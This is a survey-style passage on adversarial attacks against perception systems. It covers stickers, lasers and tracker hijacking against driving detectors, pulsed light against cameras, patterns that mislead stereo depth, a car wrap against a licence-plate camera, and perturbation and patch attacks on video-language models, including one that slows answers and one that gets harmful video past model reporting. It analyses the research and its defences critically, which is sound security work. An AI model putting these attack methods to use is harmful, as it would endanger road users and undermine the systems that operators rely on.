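To make a pattern survive changing conditions, attackers use expectation over transformation, the averaging method described earlier as a way to defeat random defences. Here the randomness comes from the scene. The attacker simulates many sizes, angles and lighting conditions and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

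average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y)

where each t is one random combination of conditions. Suppose one sticker hides a sign 95% of the time from straight ahead but 15% of the time from the side, while another hides it 65% of the time from both. If both views are equally common, the averages are 55% and 65%, so the second sticker is better.

The average covers only the conditions that the attacker simulated. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that used this method but failed from several angles, probably because its designers had left out perspective. Another attack worked across a sequence of digital images but failed on most of the sequence in the physical world. By 2018, a sticker attack had succeeded about 70% of the time in road tests at fixed speeds. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) trains software to adjust a laser as the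 scene changes, instead of using one fixed pattern for every scene.

### Trackers ignore brief errors

A driving system usually combines detections from several frames before it acts. A detector draws a box around each object in a frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time to estimate where each object is heading. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several frames, and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object for a while. For video at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite recommended limits of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete one. Under these limits, a false object that appears for five frames never gets a track, and a real car keeps its track even if the detector misses it for a second.

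An attacker who only hides an object must therefore fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues express this as a required success rate of more than 98%, because even one failure in 60 frames would be too many. If failures in different frames were independent, a 98.3% success rate would give only about a 36% chance of 60 successes in a row. In practice, a sticker that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, which makes long runs of successes more common.

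### A few false boxes can mislead a tracker

Jia and colleagues devised an attack that exploits the tracker's memory of how objects move. Between frames, the tracker uses each object's estimated speed to predict its next position, then matches that prediction to whichever new box overlaps it enough. The attack briefly hides the real box and creates a false one slightly to the side.

Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image. A false box 40 pixels to the right shares 60 pixels with it, and together they span 140, so the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. If the tracker requires 30%, it accepts the false box. If it also takes that box's position as exact, it estimates a speed of 40 pixels per frame and predicts the next box 80 pixels to the right of the original. When the real box reappears in its original position, the overlap is only 20/180, or 11%, so the tracker treats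 the real car as a new object while the old track continues in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 driving clips, using the detector YOLOv3 and a standard tracker. On average, they needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the tracker's settings.

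The consequences depend on the direction of the false movement. A parked car can appear to pull out into the road, and its false track can last two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. A car directly ahead can appear to leave the lane, but the tracker starts following it again after six frames, or 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 30 metres per second covers six metres in that time, so a crash would require a very small safety margin or a poor reaction to the missing car.

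Jia and colleagues edited recorded footage and did not use a real vehicle. They chose suitable clips by hand, knew the detector and tracker, and computed a separate patch for each attacked frame. A printed sticker cannot change its pattern between frames or disappear after the third frame. The researchers expected a physical version to work but did not build it. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) later extended attacks on tracking to pedestrians, again on benchmark videos.

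### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such results hold more widely by testing four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the US.

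The researchers chose three published sticker attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original designers. They computed each sticker using two public detectors, put it on a real stop sign or 25 mph sign, and drove towards the sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

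Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both hid a stop sign from the same car model and worked on all three runs. FTE, which had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, failed against all four cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the cars store signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within a few seconds.

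To hide a sign from a system with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates at m such moments, and the moments are independent, the two chances are

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, hiding an object at all five works 3.1% of the time. Making a false object appear at least once works 96.9% of the time. A paper that averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

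Wang and colleagues then applied this model to measurements of printed stop signs outdoors. The table covers white-box attacks on research models. The last row shows the estimated rate at which each attack would hide the sign throughout a vehicle's approach, averaged over several speeds and memory times.

| Distance to the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
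| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the model detects it in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs can register it within that short stretch. When stickers made for one model were used against other research models, the attack's estimated success rate over the car's whole approach to the sign fell to between 11.0% and 14.5%.

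Memory of stop signs does not explain which cars resisted the attacks, though. The car that was fooled had this memory, and none of the six stickers fooled the one car without it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too, but the manufacturers do not publish details of the detectors.

The road test may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be in traffic. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave each car far more time to detect the sign. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a 79% chance of hiding the sign over 30 metres at 30 mph, but only 24% at 5 mph.

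The low success rate also doesn't cover false signs, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their model predicts that false-sign attacks are easier. On research models, they estimated that SIB's false-sign version would succeed 64.2% of the time after transfer, compared with 12.4% for its hiding version.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

The light-bulb test described earlier used flicker to confuse an action-recognition model. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) instead targets how the camera forms its picture. Many cameras take short and long exposures in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays steady. An attacker's rapid light pulses brighten some exposures more than others, and the merged picture can come out dark despite the added light.

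The researchers pointed a 2-watt pulsed light at seven cameras from two metres away in a dim room. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than under steady light or under randomly timed flashing.

| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
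| Raspberry Pi HQ, not merging exposures | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are real products, but the percentages can mislead because they are measured against brightly lit scenes. On the Wyze, a home security camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. An 80% drop from 68.2 gives 13.6, so a frame as bright as the ordinary dim room would count as extreme darkening. The pulses also made the Wyze switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, compared with none of the 20 trials under the other two lighting conditions. The camera therefore responded as if the scene were dark, but the room was already dim before the researchers added any light.

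Merged exposures are not the only cause of the disruption. The Raspberry Pi HQ camera took single exposures, yet more than a quarter of its frames were at least 50% darker in both comparisons. Extreme darkening was much rarer on that camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze.

The attack also weakens with ambient light and distance. The pulses changed the iPhone's median brightness by about 60 steps on the 0–255 scale in a completely dark room, but by only 6 in a dim room with 27 lux of ambient light. At eight metres, the effect was about a fifth of its size at two metres.

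Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of it. The traffic cone in the image darkened by at least half in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, and the pedestrian stood out more from the background, though glare covered other parts of the scene. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when something blocked the way, but it showed neither during the pulses. The researchers did not observe the software's internal detections, and the car never moved, so the test does not show that OpenPilot would miss a pedestrian or steer wrongly.

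As a possible defence, they compared the exposures before merging and discarded any that were inconsistent with the others. In simulation, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. But the simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, which is longer than three frames of ordinary video.

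Attackers can also use light to exploit the way many cameras read a picture row by row. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues use LEDs to put stripes on a sign that appear in the camera's image but are invisible to people. They note that the attack is a threat only if the recognition result stays stable over time, which is the same obstacle that trackers create.

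Flashing lights can cause errors without an attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that emergency lights made detectors' confidence fluctuate, especially in low light. They tested four open-source detectors and five commercial driver-assistance devices, but no Teslas, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*.

### Stripes and stereo depth

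A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in the pictures from two lenses. The closer an object is, the further it shifts between the pictures:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.2 metres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 10 or 30 pixels matches about as well as the true shift of 20. The estimated distance could then be 20 metres or 6.7 metres.

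In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported that repeated patterns misled several stereo sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system calculated that part of it was close enough to trigger a response such as braking. They used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. The announcement, University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), gives no success rates and names no products, so it does not show how often the attack works or whether a car on sale would brake.

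An earlier study, *DepthVanish* (Xing and colleagues, 2025), suggests that stripes alone may not be enough. A plain repeated patch on an object seven metres away still gave a reading of 7.1 metres. Patches with a more carefully designed structure fooled two research models and an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera, in real conditions. The Florida group says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The two results may differ because of the patterns, their placement or the systems tested.

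*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole car with a pattern designed to mislead stereo depth. In a test with Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform, the vehicle behind kept its speed and lane and hit the patterned car. The test covered the driving decision as well as the depth reading, but it used Apollo in place of the closed software in commercial cars.

Ordinary fences can also produce misleading stripes, so the weakness is a safety problem even if nobody exploits it. The Florida researchers modified conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and they modified AI models for the same purpose. Heat sources can similarly make thermal cameras miss obstacles or detect ones that do not exist, according to University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026).

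### A patterned car and a licence-plate camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's products read licence plates and identify vehicles. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Bitdefender, a security company. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern worked, though the wheels had been a challenge.

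Most of the evidence comes from tests on substitutes for deployed systems. Swearingen developed the patterns by testing them against detection software, in about 31 million trials by his count. He says they defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, some of which are used in systems associated with Flock (TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse*, 2026). A deployed product may use different versions of those detectors or add other checks.

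The drive past the Flock camera tested a real product, but only once. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was* noted that the video of the test was still unreleased. A single miss is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same camera misses an ordinary Yaris. Repeated passes with and without the wrap, at different speeds and times of day, would give a success rate.

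### Demonstrations and malicious use

The attacks on signs, cameras and depth sensors described above were all research tests or public demonstrations. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers, and Domeke and colleagues kept their light away from open traffic.

People have also interfered with Flock cameras outside such tests, but the cases in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) involve vandalism, not adversarial patterns. Breaking a camera requires no knowledge of its software and can stop it from recording. Even if a car wrap works, a person can still see the car in the footage.

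## How do attacks carry over to models that answer questions about videos?

A video-language model takes in frames from a video together with a written question, and answers in text. An attacker who has the model's weights can make it describe something the video does not show, sometimes by changing each colour value by a single step. Attacks prepared on other models work less reliably, partly because the attacker does not know which frames the target will sample. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale.)

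### From frames to an answer

Most of these models process a video in four stages:

1. Software picks a few frames, often between 8 and 64. Taking 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video means one frame about every 19 seconds. Some systems instead skip near-duplicates or pick frames that seem relevant to the question.
2. An image encoder cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it.
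3. A connecting module compresses these descriptions into fewer tokens, the units that a language model processes.
4. The language model takes in the visual tokens and the question, and produces its answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker.

Qwen3-VL, an open model, processes sampled frames in pairs and merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. If a patch is 16 pixels wide, a pair of 448 × 448 frames has 784 patch positions and becomes 196 tokens.

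Sampling and compression both discard information. Suppose the connecting module averages four neighbouring patches. A small object that raises a feature by 1 in only one patch raises the average by 0.25, so the language model may miss it. A perturbation that raises the feature by 1 in all four patches raises the average by 1. Compression can therefore hide small details from the model while doing little to weaken a perturbation spread across the frame.

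### Weaknesses of the image encoder

Developers usually start from a pretrained encoder, and the finished model inherits that encoder's adversarial weaknesses, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026). Only four of the 65 works whose experiments the survey catalogues specifically target video.

Many encoders are public, so an attacker can study one without access to the product built on it. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations that push an open encoder's features away from those of the clean video. They did not query the target models or use their training data. They report that, in tests covering 24 video tasks, the perturbations worked against both single-task models and video-language models built on open encoders.

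Attackers with full access to the model can do much more. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) paired each source image or video with a target that showed something else, then altered the source so that each of its visual tokens resembled the token at the same position in the target. An attack counted as a complete replacement only if Qwen3-VL named the target object as the main object and answered that it was present and the source object was not.

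| Input | Budget | Model confirms the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Images | 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| Images | 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% |
| Videos | 1 | 70.3% | 35.9% |

A budget of 1 on videos had about the same effect as a budget of 4 on images. This is some evidence that video is the more vulnerable input, and unlike most such comparisons, it uses a single model. But the images and videos came from different datasets, with 469 image pairs and 128 video pairs, so the video pairs may have been easier to attack. It may also matter that Qwen3-VL processes frames in pairs. A single image fills a pair, presumably as two copies with the same perturbation, whereas in a video the attacker can perturb the two frames separately.

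The attack alters only the sampled frames, so it also fails if the model samples at a different rate. Zhang and colleagues did not require the perturbation to survive compression or rescaling, and changes of one step probably would not. When a replacement was incomplete, the model often merged the two scenes. Some complete replacements still kept parts of the original. In one example, a dog in a photograph became a tabby cat lying on the same sunlit stone steps.

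### Transfer from image-language models

*FMM-Attack* (2024) describes itself as the first attack designed for video-language models. It needs the model's weights and perturbs only key frames, which it selects by how much motion they contain. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, found that FMM-Attack transfers poorly to other models, and developed an attack that uses an image-language model as the surrogate. Their attack perturbs evenly spaced key frames, 30% of the total, to distort the surrogate's features, then copies each perturbation onto the frames that follow, up to the next key frame.

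Copying helps because the attacker does not know which frames the target will sample. It raised the average attack success rate on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, from 32.7% to 58.0%. The table shows results with BLIP-2 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. MSRVTT-QA is a second set of video questions.

| Target model | MSVD-QA, success | MSVD-QA, accuracy | MSRVTT-QA, success | MSRVTT-QA, accuracy |
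|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 48.4% | 60.9% → 34.7% | 47.9% | 39.6% → 28.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 45.5% | 49.0% → 29.3% | 53.8% | 29.2% → 19.3% |
| VideoChat | 63.1% | 60.2% → 26.1% | 62.4% | 38.9% → 18.7% |
| Video-LLaMA | 74.9% | 53.8% → 17.1% | 79.0% | 31.4% → 10.7% |

The average success rate on MSRVTT-QA is 60.8%, although the paper's abstract gives 58.26%.

These success rates overstate the damage because they count correct answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that became right. On these tests, answers often switch both ways. For example, FMM-Attack perturbations made on Chat-UniVi turned 24.8% of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's correct answers on MSRVTT-QA into wrong ones, yet that model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 31.6%. Judged by the accuracy columns, which are a better guide, the new attack still reduced the four models' correct answers by 28% to 68%.

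The attack succeeded much less often with smaller budgets. Its average success rate on MSVD-QA was 40.7% at a budget of 8 and 18.2% at a budget of 2, and the lower rate may be little more than this background switching. Video-LLaMA uses the same type of connecting module as BLIP-2, which may also have helped the attack on Video-LLaMA.

Huang and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on every frame the target sampled. It succeeded on only 52% to 69% of MSVD-QA questions, well below the success rates against classifiers at half the budget. One reason may be that the attack was weak, since the transfer attack did 11 percentage points better on Video-LLaMA. Success also depends on the question. In an example from *CAVALRY-V* (2025), which presents another transfer attack, a perturbation changed the answers to three questions that depended on the video but not to a fourth that the model could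 answer from stored knowledge.

### A benchmark with much smaller drops

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, found far milder effects. They scored each model on 100 videos by averaging accuracy and three related measures. The two worst-affected models, ShareGPT4Video and mPLUG-Owl3, lost 7.5 and 7.2 points, and their accuracy alone fell from 41% to 33% and from 58% to 51%, respectively. Accuracy rose by one to three points for three of the 16 models listed, including Claude 4 Sonnet, but with 100 videos that is a difference of one to three answers.

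The type of attack probably explains the mild results. Wang and colleagues used MI-CWA, a method designed to transfer between models, and the benchmark includes closed models such as GPT-4o, whose gradients outsiders cannot compute. They also perturbed only key frames, which left the models plenty of clean ones. A small budget cannot explain the results, because the attack used a budget of 16, twice the usual 8.

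Huang and colleagues measured how much clean frames help by varying the share of key frames in a white-box FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA, which samples eight frames.

| Share of frames chosen as key frames | Altered frames among the eight sampled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

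Altering one or two frames with FMM-Attack had little effect on models that answer questions about videos, whereas altering one well-chosen frame fooled I3D almost every time. The comparison is not quite fair, because FMM-Attack chooses frames by their motion rather than by their influence on the answer.

The benchmark's reported results also understate the effect. A drop from 41% to 33% on 100 videos means that at least 8 of the 41 correct answers became wrong, and more if some wrong answers became right. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could still pick the right answer by chance. The largest drops were bigger when the models had to describe the videos in their own words. ShareGPT4Video fell from 43% to 24% and LLaVA-Video-7B from 66% to 49%, though VideoLLaMA3 stayed at 66%.

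### Longer answers and higher running costs

A classifier does about the same amount of computation for every clip. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, so an attacker can increase its computation by making it write longer answers. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this with a universal patch, a small square of optimised pixels that covers the same corner of every frame. They computed the patch with access to the model's weights, and it also worked on videos they had not used to make it.

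The experiments tested three models on two sets of driving videos (BDDX and D²-City) and one set of general questions (VideoSimpleQA), with answers capped at 512 tokens. The growth column shows the average answer length with the patch divided by the average without it.

| Dataset | Model | Tokens | Growth | Published growth | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.4 → 333.5 | 11.7× | 67.1× | 1.12 → 9.38 |
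| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 → 394.6 | 197.3× | 197.3× | 0.16 → 15.57 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 → 411.5 | 205.7× | 205.7× | 0.38 → 11.47 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89.4 → 352.2 | 3.9× | 6.5× | 2.72 → 9.69 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 29.0 → 169.6 | 5.9× | 30.6× | 1.22 → 6.86 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 30.7 → 462.6 | 15.1× | 17.9× | 1.05 → 12.67 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.0 → 163.8 | 54.6× | 54.6× | 0.70 → 4.90 |
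| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 → 254.8 | 127.4× | 127.4× | 0.73 → 10.66 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 → 233.6 | 116.8× | 116.8× | 0.38 → 6.64 |

The headline figure of 205-fold growth is correct, but it is measured against a normal answer of only two tokens. Four of the published ratios do not match the averages, perhaps because Tang and colleagues averaged the ratios for individual videos. They also claim that delay grew more than 15-fold, but they seem to have mistaken seconds for a ratio. On BDDX, the patch added 15.4 seconds to Qwen3-VL's answers, making them about 97 times slower. Across the table, the slowdown ranges from 3.6 to 97 times, and the added delay from about 4 to 15 seconds.

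The universal patch did not work on every dataset. One made for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX also worked on D²-City, where answers averaged 487 tokens, but on VideoSimpleQA they averaged 63 tokens, shorter than that model's normal answers. Replacing the solid, visible patch with faint, bounded noise did not work either, and Qwen3-VL still answered in two tokens.

In one test on Qwen3-VL, the attack was weaker when the model took in more frames. With the patch, the model produced 371 tokens when it took in 8 frames and 173 when it took in 16. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer frames relies more on the patch.

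In a simulated driving system, the delays accumulated because each question had to wait for the previous answer. Limiting the length of answers would prevent most of this delay. For a yes-or-no question, a limit of a few tokens would remove nearly all of it, though the system would still not get a usable answer. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, recommends stopping any request that exceeds a set energy or time limit.

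### Defences applied to the sampled frames

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven purification and similar defences against attacks in which a video contains harmful material that a person would notice but the model fails to report. These attacks add no faint perturbation. In omission attacks, sampling misses most or all of the frames that contain the material. In suppression attacks, every sampled frame contains it, but the model loses it during later processing.

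The study covered five models, five attacks and three kinds of content, which gives 825 combinations with 100 videos each. Zhu and colleagues used only videos whose harmful content the undefended model had missed, so the detection rate without a defence was zero. With a defence, it averaged 4.9% for omission attacks and 3.0% for suppression attacks.

Cleaning cannot restore a frame that the software never sampled, which explains the first figure. To explain the second, Zhu and colleagues reduced or removed token compression while using two of the stronger defences. Average detection of suppressed content rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, so compression was discarding some of the evidence. But most of the content still went undetected, and keeping every patch in a 2 × 2 block quadruples the number of visual tokens to process. The test also used only videos with harmful content, so it could not measure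 any increase in false alarms.

The choice of model accounted for 25.4% of the variation in detection rates and the choice of defence for 3.1%. Model, defence, attack and content type, taken separately, explained less than half of the variation, so a defence might still matter for a particular model or attack. VideoPure, the study's only defence designed for video, needs closely spaced frames and averaged 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for the ten image defences.

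These results do not show how well the defences would work against faint perturbations, which most of them were designed to remove. Zhu and colleagues also left out adversarially trained image encoders such as FARE, because using one means changing the model. Such encoders address the weakness that Lu and colleagues exploited, but they cannot recover content that sampling missed.
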